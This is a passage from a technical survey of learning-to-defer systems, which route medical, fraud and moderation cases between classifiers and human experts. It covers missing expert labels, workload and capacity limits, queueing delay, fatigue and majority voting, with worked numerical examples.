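Another remedy fills in the experts' missing answers and then trains a standard deferral system on the completed records. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for a single expert who has labelled only part of the data. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, describe the procedure and apply it to several experts. The procedure first trains a model to imitate the expert, using the cases the expert answered as labelled examples and the rest as unlabelled examples. Semi-supervised learning can use the unlabelled examples to work out which cases resemble each other. The model's predictions then replace the missing answers.

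Errors in the imitation carry over into the router, and even a good imitation can make the router overestimate an expert. Suppose a dermatologist recognises 60% of melanomas of a certain kind and has labelled 30% of the images of them. The model predicts "melanoma" for all the other images, because that is the dermatologist's most common answer. In the completed records, the dermatologist appears to be right on 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 88% of these images. Drawing each missing answer at random from the model's predicted probabilities would keep the figure near 60%.

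### Missing answers as hidden variables

Nguyen and colleagues prefer to infer the missing answers while they train the router. They assume that each true label came from one member of the team, either an expert or the classifier, and treat that member's identity as hidden too. The router gives each member a probability, and a separate neural network for each expert predicts that expert's answers. Training follows the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

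1. With all the networks fixed, estimate for each case which member the label came from and what the missing answers were.
2. With these estimates fixed, update the networks. The router learns to predict the member, each expert's network learns from that expert's recorded and inferred answers, and the classifier learns from the true labels.

For example, suppose the router gives the classifier a probability of 0.4 for some film and two radiologists 0.3 each. The classifier puts a probability of 0.5 on the true label. Radiologist 1 read the film correctly. Radiologist 2 did not read it, but the network for radiologist 2 puts 0.6 on the true label. Without the approximations that Nguyen and colleagues use, the first step multiplies each router probability by the matching probability of the true label, which is 1 for radiologist 1. The results are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.18, or 29%, 44% and 26% of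 their total. The router then moves towards these shares, so radiologist 1's probability rises and radiologist 2's falls, though by much less than it would have after a wrong answer.

The same calculation raises the probability that radiologist 2 would have read the film correctly from 0.60 to 0.71, because it allows for radiologist 2 having supplied the true label, when in fact none of the readers did. This step therefore overestimates the accuracy of the missing answers, especially for experts the router is already more likely to choose, and only the recorded answers limit the error.

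With complete records, the method maximises the same kind of blended probability as Hemmer and colleagues' mixture of experts, so it has the same inconsistency.

### Controlling workload during training

Without further limits, the router tends to send most cases to the strongest experts. Nguyen and colleagues add a step that keeps each member's average share of the cases within a chosen range. The method picks the shares closest to the original ones that satisfy these limits. It multiplies each member's probability by a factor that stays the same across cases, then rescales the probabilities.

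Suppose expert A has a probability of 0.90 on one case and 0.60 on another, expert B has 0.10 and 0.40, and the two experts should get equal work. Multiplying A's probabilities by 0.27 and rescaling so that each case's probabilities sum to 1 gives A 0.71 and 0.29. A keeps the first case, where A's lead over B is larger, and B gets the second.

The limits apply to averages over the training cases, so the shares can differ on new cases. In a test on images of colon tissue, the researchers set a target for the classifier to keep 50% of cases, and it kept 54% to 55%.

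In that test, which used two pathologists, giving both the same amount of work lowered system accuracy from 90.13% to 89.69%. With three pathologists and a target of 25% for the classifier, the best pathologist received 46% of all images when expert workloads were not limited. Giving the pathologists equal shares lowered accuracy from 97.42% to 96.35%. Nguyen and colleagues consider such losses small compared with the risk of tiring out the best reader. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a case on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50.

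### Results with missing answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, from which they removed some of the experts' answers at random. For the photographs of CIFAR-100, they simulated two experts, each always right on half of the 20 broad categories and wrong half the time on the others. The other three datasets have recorded human answers. The table gives system accuracy in percent, averaged over coverage levels from 0 to 100%. Where two versions of imputation gave different results, it shows the range.

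| Dataset and experts | Answers missing | Skipping absent experts | Imputation | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 2 simulated | 30% | 72.8 | 67.0–67.4 | 73.3 |
| Photographs, 2 simulated | 70% | 67.7 | 65.5–66.5 | 71.2 |
| Colon tissue, 2 pathologists | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| Colon tissue, 2 pathologists | 70% | 87.1 | 86.9–87.1 | 88.4 |
| Mouse bone, 8 annotators | 30% | 79.7 | 81.0–81.9 | 83.5 |
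| Mouse bone, 8 annotators | 70% | 81.3 | 80.6–82.6 | 83.1 |
| Chest X-rays, 1 radiologist | 20% | 91.8 | 91.4–92.3 | 93.4 |

The hidden-variable method did best in every comparison, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Imputation did worst on the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the simulated experts made mistakes at random, so similar images did not get similar answers and imputation had no pattern to learn.

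With complete records, all the methods are the same algorithm, which scored 89.5 on colon tissue and 79.6 on mouse bone. Surprisingly, the hidden-variable method beat both scores with 30% of the answers missing. The researchers attribute this to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. On mouse bone, the annotator who was most accurate in training, at 86.6%, was right on only 84.5% of the test images, while another with almost the same training accuracy was right on 87.6%. A router that relies on the annotator who seemed best in training does worse than one that divides the images among several, and giving the experts equal shares did improve accuracy on this dataset. The researchers report only one figure for each setting and don't give the variation between runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

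The method also needs one network per expert. With eight annotators, training took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4.4 hours when skipping absent experts and 27 to 30 hours when using imputation. For teams of hundreds, Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar experts or using a single network that takes each expert's description as input.

### Why some answers are missing

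Gaps in the records are easiest to handle when they are random, but in a working clinic there is usually a reason why a radiologist has read one film and not another. Suppose a senior radiologist reads 95% of routine films and 80% of difficult ones correctly, and a junior colleague 90% and 65%. If 80% of the senior's past films were difficult but only 20% of the junior's were, the senior was right on 83% of them and the junior on 85%, so the junior looks better overall despite being worse on both kinds of film.

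A model of α_j(x) corrects this if x shows which films are difficult, because it compares the two radiologists on similar films. It fails if, for instance, a nurse sent the senior the difficult films after talking to the patients and nobody recorded why. Among films with the same x, the ones the senior read were then harder, and no adjustment based on x can remove this bias.

Gao and colleagues require that past assignments depended only on recorded information and that every option had some chance of being chosen for every kind of case. They weight each record by the inverse of the estimated probability that the case would go to the person who received it. If the senior received one in five routine films, each of those counts five times. The human expertise model does not need these weights if it is flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately. A simpler model may need them, because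 it would otherwise fit the senior's accuracy on difficult films and fit the few routine ones poorly.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Records can also lack the true label. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if somebody approved the loan. Gao and colleagues study decisions like this, where the records show only the reward of the action taken. To evaluate a new policy on old records, they multiply each observed reward by the new policy's probability of taking that action, divided by the earlier decision-maker's probability of taking it. If an analyst approved 25% of some type of application, evaluating a policy that always approves would mean counting the result of each approval four times and ignoring the refusals.

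For teams of several people, the published formula also divides the algorithm's reward by the probability that a particular person would get the case. On average, this counts the algorithm's reward once for every person on the team. With three people, the algorithm looks three times as valuable as it is, so the router would defer too little. Leaving out this extra division solves the problem.

Weighting cannot help with actions that nobody ever took. Gao and colleagues give the example of an airline employee who never offers twice the fare as compensation for a minor delay. The formula counts the reward for that offer as zero, so it undervalues any policy that sometimes makes the offer. For tasks with two possible actions and two outcomes, they suggest assuming that an action the experts never take would have led to the worse outcome. This is reasonable if the experts avoid the action because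 they know it fails, but wrong if they avoid it out of habit, and the records cannot show which.

Assigning some cases at random solves the problem of unrecorded reasons for assignment. A clinic with 1,000 films a week and five radiologists could send 5% of the films to a randomly chosen radiologist. Each would read about ten random films a week, so collecting 64 answers from each would take six or seven weeks. If a random reader is 10 points less accurate than the router's choice, this lowers overall accuracy by half a point. Learning about an action that nobody takes requires trying it. A bank might do this with a few small loans, but it would often be unethical for a hospital.

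### When the experts' own votes are the truth

In the colon tissue data, the true label is the majority vote of the same three pathologists the system is supposed to evaluate. By this standard, they were right on 91%, 87% and 99% of the images. If every image had a majority, these figures mean only that the pathologists were outvoted on 9%, 13% and 1%, and that all three agreed on the remaining 77%. The mouse bone data also uses its annotators' majority vote as the true label.

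Scoring experts against the majority vote tends to make good experts look worse and weak ones look better. Suppose three readers choose between two labels and make independent mistakes, with one right 95% of the time and the other two 70%. The strong reader agrees with the majority on 89% of cases and each weak reader on 79%, so a 25-point gap in accuracy appears as a 10-point gap in agreement. If the readers share their mistakes, all of them look better than they are. Three radiologists who always miss the same nodules would appear perfect on those films.

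Random assignment does not help here, because the error is in the labels. Leaving an expert's own vote out of the majority avoids comparing the expert with themselves, but the other experts' mistakes remain. A clinic needs an independent reference for at least some cases, such as a biopsy or the patient's later diagnosis.

### Experts with little data or few suitable cases

An estimate of a part-time radiologist's competence from 50 recorded answers is much noisier than a colleague's from 5,000, even if both samples are random. A shared model or shrinkage towards the average reduces the noise, and more answers from the part-timer reduce it further. These answers can come from cases assigned at random or by any other rule that depends only on recorded information.

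A small specialist field causes trouble even when every expert has answered every case. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, consider teams in which one expert is the best choice for most cases. Their experts are simulated or are themselves models. A router can do fairly well in training by nearly always choosing the dominant expert, and so fail to learn when to use the specialists. Their loss for one case is

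Σ_k w_k · log Σ_i exp((s_i − s_k) / ρ_k)

where s_k is the router's score for expert k and w_k is larger for experts with lower cost on that case. If every ρ_k is 1, this is an ordinary softmax loss. A smaller ρ_k makes the loss rise faster when expert k's score falls behind the others. Cortes and colleagues recommend smaller values for experts who are seldom the best choice.

In one test on small photographs, three simulated experts covered 70%, 20% and 10% of the data. An earlier two-stage method sent only 0.04% of the photographs to the third expert. With the new loss, that share rose to 10.07% and the error rate fell from 34.88% to 33.65%.

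However, the correction can rank a less accurate expert higher. Cortes and colleagues state a consistency bound for all positive values of ρ, but it cannot hold in general when the values differ. If expert 1 is right 60% of the time with ρ_1 = 2, and expert 2 is right 40% of the time with ρ_2 = 1, the average loss is lowest when expert 2 has the higher score. The values of ρ therefore need testing on held-out cases. The loss also uses every expert's result on every case, so it does not solve the problem of missing answers.

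### Experts who were not there during training

When a radiologist from another hospital covers a shift, a router trained on the usual team has no score for that person. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a router that takes a description ψ of the available expert as input. The optimal rule is the same as before, except that competence now depends on the expert as well as x.

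The description of a new expert can be a list of facts, such as years of practice and qualifications, or it can come from a context set, which is a small number of cases with true labels and the expert's answers. Tailor and colleagues use a context set in two ways. The first fine-tunes a model of a typical expert on the context set. The second uses a network to turn each example into a list of numbers and combine these into a single description, with no further training for a new expert. A version with attention gives more weight to examples that resemble the current case. For an infant's film, it would rely mainly on how the new radiologist read other infants' films.

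Suppose the network gives each label k a score s_k(x) and an expert with description ψ a score s_D(x, ψ). The softmax loss for a case with true label y is

Σ_e [ −log( exp(s_y(x)) / Z_e ) − 1{m_e = y} · log( exp(s_D(x, ψ_e)) / Z_e ) ]

where the sum runs over the experts who answered the case, and Z_e = exp(s_D(x, ψ_e)) + Σ_k exp(s_k(x)). Each expert competes only with the labels, in a separate softmax, so experts who did not answer can be left out without harm. Different cases can even have answers from entirely different people. Tailor and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent.

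Their system decides whether to defer to the one expert who is available. It could also choose among several, because the ratio exp(s_D(x, ψ)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x)) equals the expert's competence at the minimum of the loss. A clinic could compute this ratio for everyone on duty and compare the results.

The alternative is to treat every newcomer as an average expert. Suppose half of all dermatologists recognise a certain lesion 95% of the time and the other half 55%, while the classifier is right 80% of the time. The average dermatologist is right 75% of the time, so a router built for the average expert never defers these lesions. A router that can distinguish the two groups defers when a dermatologist from the better group is on duty. If one is on duty half the time, accuracy on these lesions rises from 80% to 87.5%.

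A small context set can reveal only large differences. If 15% of its 50 films show infants, the router has seven or eight examples of how the new radiologist reads infant films. An accuracy of 80% on so few films has a standard error of about 15 points, so the router must rely heavily on what it learned about other radiologists. This works only if the newcomer is from the same population as the experts in the training data. Bary and colleagues mention a later approach that describes each expert by an explicit Bayesian estimate of performance, which people can inspect more easily than a learned description.

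### Learning while experts come and go

All the methods so far learn from past records. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the router learns during use, while the set of available experts changes. In each round t, the system receives a case x_t and the list of available experts. It either answers with one of the K labels or defers to one of these experts. It then finds out whether the chosen option was right and what it cost, but gets no feedback on the other options. For example, if the system answers "pneumonia" and is wrong, it does not learn the true diagnosis.

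A router that always chose the highest-scoring option might never detect that another had become better, so with a small probability γ_t the system picks at random from all the labels and available experts. With four labels, three available experts and γ_t = 0.14, each of the seven options has a 2% chance of being chosen this way. When a low-scoring expert gets a case at random and is right, the update counts that result 50 times to make up for the cases the expert did not get. This keeps the estimated loss correct on average but makes it noisy. Experts who are off duty are excluded from both the choice and the update.

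Dang and colleagues measure success by regret, the system's total expected loss minus that of the best fixed policy of the same kind on the same cases. For linear scores, they prove that regret after T cases is at most of order

B · R · N^(3/2) · T^(2/3)

where N = K + J is the number of labels and experts, B limits the size of the model's weights and R limits the size of the inputs. T^(2/3) is 100 for 1,000 cases and 10,000 for a million, so the average loss per case from having to learn shrinks by a factor of ten, from 0.1 to 0.01, before multiplying by the other factors. These matter. With seven options, N^(3/2) is 18.5, and even if B · R and the hidden constant are both 1, the bound is below the total number of cases only after about 6,400 of them. The proof also assumes that a single linear policy minimises the surrogate loss on every case. Experts' skills may change over time, but only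 in ways that this one policy can capture from its inputs.

Under a low-noise condition, the bound improves to order √T, which is 1,000 for a million cases. Dang and colleagues give each label a weight equal to its class probability and each available expert a weight of one minus the expected cost. The condition requires the best option to have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total weight, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. But the labels' weights add up to one, and an expert's weight is at most one, so no expert can have more than half the total. The condition therefore holds only if one label is almost certain and the available experts are nearly worthless, so the improved bound does not apply to the cases for which a clinic needs a deferral policy. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as theoretical and do not claim that their test data meet it.

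They tested the method on 100,000 Reuters news stories with four topics and three simulated experts. Each expert always recognised two of the topics and guessed on the other two, and the experts' areas of expertise and availability changed during the test. The system kept sending experts mostly stories they could classify, and its accuracy rose. This version used a different update rule from the one in the proof and explored more at first, choosing at random half the time for the first 400 stories.

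Random choices are a bigger problem in a hospital than in sorting news. With four labels and three experts, four in seven random choices are random diagnoses. A hospital could limit exploration to qualified experts and learn the labels from confirmed diagnoses, but Dang and colleagues' proofs do not cover that version.

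## Assigning cases when experts have limited time

The optimal rule assigns each case separately, which works only if every expert has time for all the cases they receive. Alves and colleagues point out that if one analyst is more accurate than the classifier and every colleague on all kinds of cases, the rule assigns every case to that analyst. If a fraud team gets 1,000 alerts a day and each analyst can review 100, that analyst could review only a tenth of them.

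A simple fix is to assign cases in order and, once the best expert's day is full, use the next best. This can waste the best expert's time, for example when two experts have room for one case each.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Case B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If case A comes first, it goes to expert 1 and case B is left for expert 2, for an expected 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct answers. Giving B to expert 1 and A to expert 2 raises this to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. Expert 1 is better than expert 2 at both cases but should take B, where their lead is larger, even though they are less accurate on B than on A. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when one of two decision-makers is at least as good on every case but can take only a fixed share of them, it should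 take the cases where its lead is largest.

### Assigning a whole batch

The system has to look at several cases together to find such swaps. Alves and colleagues divide the cases into batches, such as one day's alerts, and limit how many cases each expert can receive per batch. The length of time a batch covers matters because a workload that is balanced over a month can still be impossible on a particular day.

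Let P_ia be the estimated probability that decision-maker a, who is either an expert or the classifier, answers case i correctly. Let A_ia be 1 if a gets the case and 0 otherwise, and let H_j be expert j's limit. The system chooses the assignment that maximises

Σ_i Σ_a P_ia · A_ia

under two conditions:

- Σ_a A_ia = 1 for every case i, so exactly one decision-maker answers it;
- Σ_i A_ij ≤ H_j for every expert j.

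The published formula shows a minimum, but according to the text, the aim is to maximise correct decisions. To fix each expert's workload exactly, an organisation can replace ≤ with =, but some experts will then get cases that the classifier would answer better.

The classifier and the human expertise model produce the probabilities, and the limits are used only in this last step, so the team can change from day to day without retraining. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset for testing deferral systems, can include such changes by making a share of the experts absent from each batch and varying the limits of the others.

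Alves and colleagues use a general-purpose solver and warn that solution times can grow exponentially with problem size. They saw no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. With only the two conditions above, however, assigning cases is the transportation problem from operations research, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. A general solver becomes useful when there are more conditions, such as requiring the same analyst to review all applications from one household.

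### A price for each expert

Subtracting a penalty u_j from α_j(x) for each expert j can produce the same assignment. Each case goes to the expert with the highest α_j(x) − u_j, or to the classifier if its confidence is higher. In the example with two cases, suppose only expert 1 has a penalty. Case A goes to expert 2 if 0.95 − u_1 < 0.90, which requires u_1 > 0.05. Case B stays with expert 1 if 0.90 − u_1 > 0.60, which requires u_1 < 0.30. Any penalty between 0.05 and 0.30 therefore gives the best assignment.

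The calculation is the same as for consultation prices, except that each expert's penalty reflects the scarcity of their time instead of the expense of consulting them. An expert with time to spare has a penalty of zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy has this form whenever each decision-maker must get a fixed share of the cases.

Suppose the prices lead to an assignment that exactly fills the day of every expert with a price above zero. Each case went to the option with the highest net value, so this assignment has the highest possible total of correct answers minus prices. Any other assignment within the limits has at most the same total price, so it cannot have more correct answers.

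In the clinic with three radiologists, the optimal rule sent the chest specialist all the films with faint nodules, which make up 25 of every 100 films. If the specialist has time for only 10, the other 15 should go to the generalist, who previously received no films but reads these more accurately than the classifier does (0.80 against 0.70). System accuracy then falls from 94.7% to 92.9%. Giving the specialist time for one more film would add 0.12 expected correct answers, the difference between the specialist's accuracy of 0.92 and the generalist's 0.80. If the system subtracts 0.12 from the specialist's score as a penalty for using limited time, the two experts tie on these films, so the system still needs the 10-film limit to decide how many each of them gets.

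No single uncertainty threshold could make this change, because a threshold controls how many films go to people, and that number stays at 40. When J experts have separate limits, the policy may need J different penalties, one for assigning cases to each expert.

Some cases also take longer than others. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a chatbot that passes unsolved requests to a human agent, who needs more time for some types of request than for others. Its equations imply that the price of a request is the price per minute of the agent's time multiplied by the average number of minutes the request takes. If a minute of a radiologist's time has a price of 0.01, a five-minute film has a price of 0.05 and a twenty-minute scan has a price of 0.20.

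### The fraud-review experiment

Alves and colleagues tested batch assignment on synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the system decided who would review each alert. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three values of λ, the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. Each scenario had its own team of nine simulated analysts, whose errors depended on the details of the application. The system learned from about 2,900 past answers per analyst, with only one answer per alert.

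The researchers ran 25 variations of each scenario, combining five random histories with five sets of limits. One set required each analyst and the classifier to take exactly a tenth of the alerts, and the other four varied the shares around a tenth. The table shows the average loss per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1.

| Alert rate | λ | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | Joint assignment |
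|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Lower | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| Lower | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| Higher | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Higher | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| Higher | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

At the main cost ratio of 0.057, joint assignment reduced costs by 15% compared with random assignment at the lower alert rate and by 9% at the higher one. The one-vs-all system reduced costs by 9% at the lower rate but did not reduce them at the higher rate.

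The two learned systems differ in two ways, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed to the joint system's advantage. The one-vs-all system had a separate model for each analyst and assigned alerts one by one, moving to the next-best analyst when the best was full. The joint system had one model for the whole team and assigned the batch together. Alves and colleagues credit the shared model, but the example with two cases shows that assigning cases one by one can by itself lead to worse assignments. Testing each kind of model with each way of assigning would separate the two effects.

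Joint assignment did not clearly beat random assignment in the scenario with the lower alert rate and the smallest penalty for false alarms. It did better in only 56% of the variations, which could be chance. With this penalty, both systems were worse than chance at ranking an analyst's answers by how likely they were to be right, probably because the records contained too few of the most heavily penalized errors. One missed fraud counted as much as 88 false alarms, but the analysts missed fraud on only 0.3% of alerts, or about nine times in 2,900 answers. The ranking was just as poor at the higher alert rate, yet joint assignment's total penalty there was 15% lower than random assignment's. Alves and colleagues note that a system can still gain by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

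The published method also omits a weight that matters once cases compete for the same expert. The researchers trained their models on records weighted by the cost of an error, so the scores rank the decision-makers correctly on any single application but are not comparable between applications. With λ = 0.057, an application with a 30% chance of fraud has about 4.5 times the average weight of one with a 2% chance. The same improvement in score therefore saves about 4.5 times as much on the riskier application, but the batch objective counts both equally. Multiplying each application's scores by λ · (1 − η_1(x)) + η_1(x), where η_1(x) is its probability of fraud, would correct this.

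### Setting prices as cases arrive

With batch assignment, the first case has to wait until the last one arrives. When answers are urgent, the system can instead adjust the prices after every case. In Wu and colleagues' method, each decision-maker has a counter that rises by 1 when they get a case and falls by their target share after every case, but never below zero. The price is the counter multiplied by a constant η.

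Suppose an expert should get 10% of the cases and η is 0.5, the value used in the main tests. Each case the expert receives raises their price by 0.45, and each case that goes elsewhere lowers it by 0.05. Right after the expert receives a case, the price is so high that they will probably not get the next one, however well it suits them. With η = 0.01, each case received raises the price by only 0.009, but the expert's workload can drift further from its target.

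The guarantees have the same trade-off. The pricing method adds at most η to the average loss per case, while the bound on the counters grows as η shrinks. With η = 0.5, the loss guarantee allows up to 50 additional errors per hundred cases, so it offers no practical assurance.

Collecting a moderate number of cases before assigning them can improve results. In a test on bank marketing data, with two models as the decision-makers, batches of 100 gave a small but consistent improvement over immediate assignment. Intermediate batch sizes had the lowest error. Small batches enforced the limits unevenly, and large ones delayed learning from the outcomes.

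### Queues and delay

So far, a case that exceeds an expert's limit has gone to someone else, but in many workplaces it waits. *Queue & AI* (2026) gives the average wait for a single reviewer as the product of three factors: the average handling time, a factor for how much handling times vary, and ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a case takes six minutes on average and the variability factor is 1, the average wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 54 minutes at 90% and 114 minutes at 95%. A few more deferrals to a busy expert can therefore considerably delay the other cases waiting for that expert.

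Delay is particularly harmful in content moderation because a harmful post can stay visible while it waits for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms typically send a post to a person if its estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed thresholds. This overloads reviewers when many borderline posts arrive and wastes their time when few do. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the loss this would avoid exceeds the loss from the delay it would cause. They estimate the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, so review must avoid a larger loss when more of these posts are in the queue.

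In October 2026, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* derived the optimal threshold for a language model backed by a pool of experts with a single queue. The model answers each query with one of G confidence levels, and the system either accepts the answer or adds the query to the queue. The experts are always right. An accepted wrong answer costs c_e, each review has a fixed cost, and each waiting query adds a cost in every round. The optimal policy defers if

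h < 1 − M(b)/c_e

where h is the model's accuracy at that confidence level and b is the number of queries waiting. M(b) is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in future costs from lengthening the queue. It also depends on how many rounds remain.

In the main tests, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. If the experts finished every review immediately, the threshold would be 0.75. With a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round, the threshold is at most 0.69 even when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows. In a simulation with different penalties, raising the chance of finishing a review in a round from 20% to 100% increased the average threshold from 0.27 to 0.875 and the share of correct answers from 77% to 99%.

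The accuracies h are unknown at the start, and the system can check an answer only by deferring the query and waiting for an expert's review. If the system relies on the observed average, and the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to confirm the model's answers, it can stop deferring at that level and never get the data to correct its estimate. The proposed method instead uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which approaches the observed average only after many reviews.

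In a test with 100,000 medical exam questions, the cautious method's loss was about 100 higher than the optimal policy's, while the loss from the method that used plain averages was about 2,240 higher. Accounting for the queue also mattered. In a shorter test with slow experts, the queue was full 41% to 56% of the time under two methods that ignored it.

The guarantee limits the method's regret relative to the optimal policy that knows all the accuracies and faces the same queue. Over T queries, regret is at most of order √(G · T), apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. If every accuracy is either equal to the threshold or at least a fixed distance from it, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

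These queueing models determine when to defer a case, but not which of several specialists should get it. Lykouris and Weng's work and the October model both assume that reviewers are never wrong, and Montanari and colleagues model only one human agent. With a team of specialists, a policy could apply a penalty for assigning a case to an expert that increases with the length of that expert's queue, but none of these guarantees covers such a policy.

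### Fatigue

A fixed daily limit on cases doesn't account for changes in an expert's accuracy during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The best expert to choose in the early morning may therefore no longer be the best by late morning, even if they have half their daily limit left.

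*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert's accuracy as depending on how many cases that person has already received. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, soon peaks at 95% and later falls towards 50%. Each deferral affects the expert's accuracy on later cases, so the router should sometimes save a tiring expert for a harder case later. The system learns to do this while keeping the workload between a lower and an upper limit. It outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy, but the tests used simulated experts whose accuracy followed such curves.

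*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* gives the router the expert's recent results instead of assuming a performance curve. However, the router receives results only for the cases it defers. If it stops using an expert after a run of mistakes, it may not detect that the expert has recovered after a break.

### Workload and performance appraisal

When cases are assigned well, the best expert can look ordinary because they get the harder cases, like the senior radiologist whose past films were mostly difficult. In the example with two cases, expert 1 is better at both but gets the harder one, and both experts are right 90% of the time on the work they receive. If the experts handled equal numbers of cases, those counts would not show how much harder expert 1's work was either.

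Alves and colleagues warn that this could be unfair to analysts, whose employers routinely evaluate their performance. They suggest periodically giving each expert some randomly chosen cases, so that everyone's results come from the same mix. These random cases can also be used to retrain the system.

Comparing analysts fairly takes many random cases. If one analyst is right 90% of the time and another 80%, then after 100 random cases each, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of 5 points. The true gap of 10 points is only two standard errors, barely enough to distinguish it from chance. The comparison must also exclude cases that the router assigned, because they would reintroduce the bias.

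## Consulting several experts on one case

The policies described so far send each case to at most one expert. A clinic can also have several radiologists read the same film and combine their answers. This takes more of their time, so it is worthwhile only if the combined answer improves on the best single answer enough to justify the additional readings.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three radiologists are each right 85% of the time about whether a film shows pneumonia, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

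0.85³ + 3 · 0.85² · 0.15 = 0.939

The vote is 8.9 points more accurate than a single reader. Each further pair of readers adds less than the last, so the best panel size depends on the price of a reading. The table shows accuracy minus the total price of the readings.

| Readers | Majority is right | Net value, price 0.01 each | Net value, price 0.02 each | Net value, price 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
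| 1 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.909 | 0.879 | 0.789 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.873 | 0.723 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.918 | 0.848 | 0.638 |

Five readers are best at a price of 0.01, three at 0.02 and one at 0.05.

A second opinion alone does not improve the vote, because two readers who disagree produce a tie, but it shows which films need a third reader. The first two readers disagree on 25.5% of films. If the clinic calls the third reader only for those, it gets the same answers as a full panel of three, using an average of 2.255 readings per film instead of three. At a price of 0.05 per reading, the net value is about 0.83, which makes a panel used this way worth its price.

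Three such readers are still less accurate than one specialist who is right 95% of the time. If the router can find that specialist, sending the film to one person is cheaper and more accurate. Adding two colleagues and taking the majority vote improves on the specialist alone only if each colleague is right more than about 81% of the time. With two colleagues who are right 85% of the time, the majority is right 96.5% of the time. With two who are right 70% of the time, accuracy falls to 88.9%, because they too often outvote the specialist when they are wrong.

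A weighted vote prevents this loss. If the mistakes are independent, the best weight for a reader with competence α is log(α / (1 − α)). The specialist gets a weight of 2.94 and colleagues at 0.70 get 0.85 each, so together they cannot overrule the specialist. Colleagues at 0.85 get 1.73 each, which is enough to overrule the specialist if they agree.

### Shared mistakes

Radiologists often find the same films difficult. Suppose the three readers with 0.85 accuracy all misread the same 10% of films, perhaps because the disease is barely visible, and make independent mistakes on the rest. Each is then right on 94.4% of the remaining films. The majority is right on 99.1% of those, or 89.2% of all films, so the gain from voting falls from 8.9 points to 4.2. If the readers share all their mistakes, the gain is zero.

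A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single reader. Suppose that whenever one of the three readers is wrong, exactly one colleague is wrong too, and each pair errs together equally often. Each reader is still right on 85% of films, but the majority is wrong on 22.5%. If no two readers were ever wrong on the same film, the majority would always be right. The value of a panel therefore depends on how its members' errors overlap as well as on their competence, while a router can choose a single expert using competence alone.

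Measuring the overlap requires films that several people have read. If each radiologist has read a random 30% of 1,000 films, any two have about 90 in common. Both would be wrong on about two of those films if their mistakes were independent, and on about nine with the shared 10%. A clinic could probably tell these two situations apart, but not if the difference were much smaller. It should also have the radiologists answer before they talk to each other, since discussion can spread one radiologist's mistake to the others.

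### Conformal sets of experts

The best panel may differ from case to case. Verma and colleagues select it with conformal prediction, the technique that Bary and colleagues use to list plausible labels, except that here the list contains experts. The method is meant for organisations where asking one more person costs little, for instance because the system can message several experts at once. Its first version works as follows:

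1. The router estimates each expert's competence α̂_j(x) and ranks the experts from highest to lowest.
2. For each held-out case that the system would defer, it adds up the estimates from the top of the ranking until the total includes every expert who answered correctly.
3. It sets the cut-off so that a share 1 − ε of these totals are no higher, with a small correction for the number of cases.
4. For a new case, it adds up the estimates in the same way until the total reaches the cut-off. The experts included so far form the set, and the majority of them decides.

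With a cut-off of 1.6 and estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the first two experts are enough. With estimates of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, the set must include all three.

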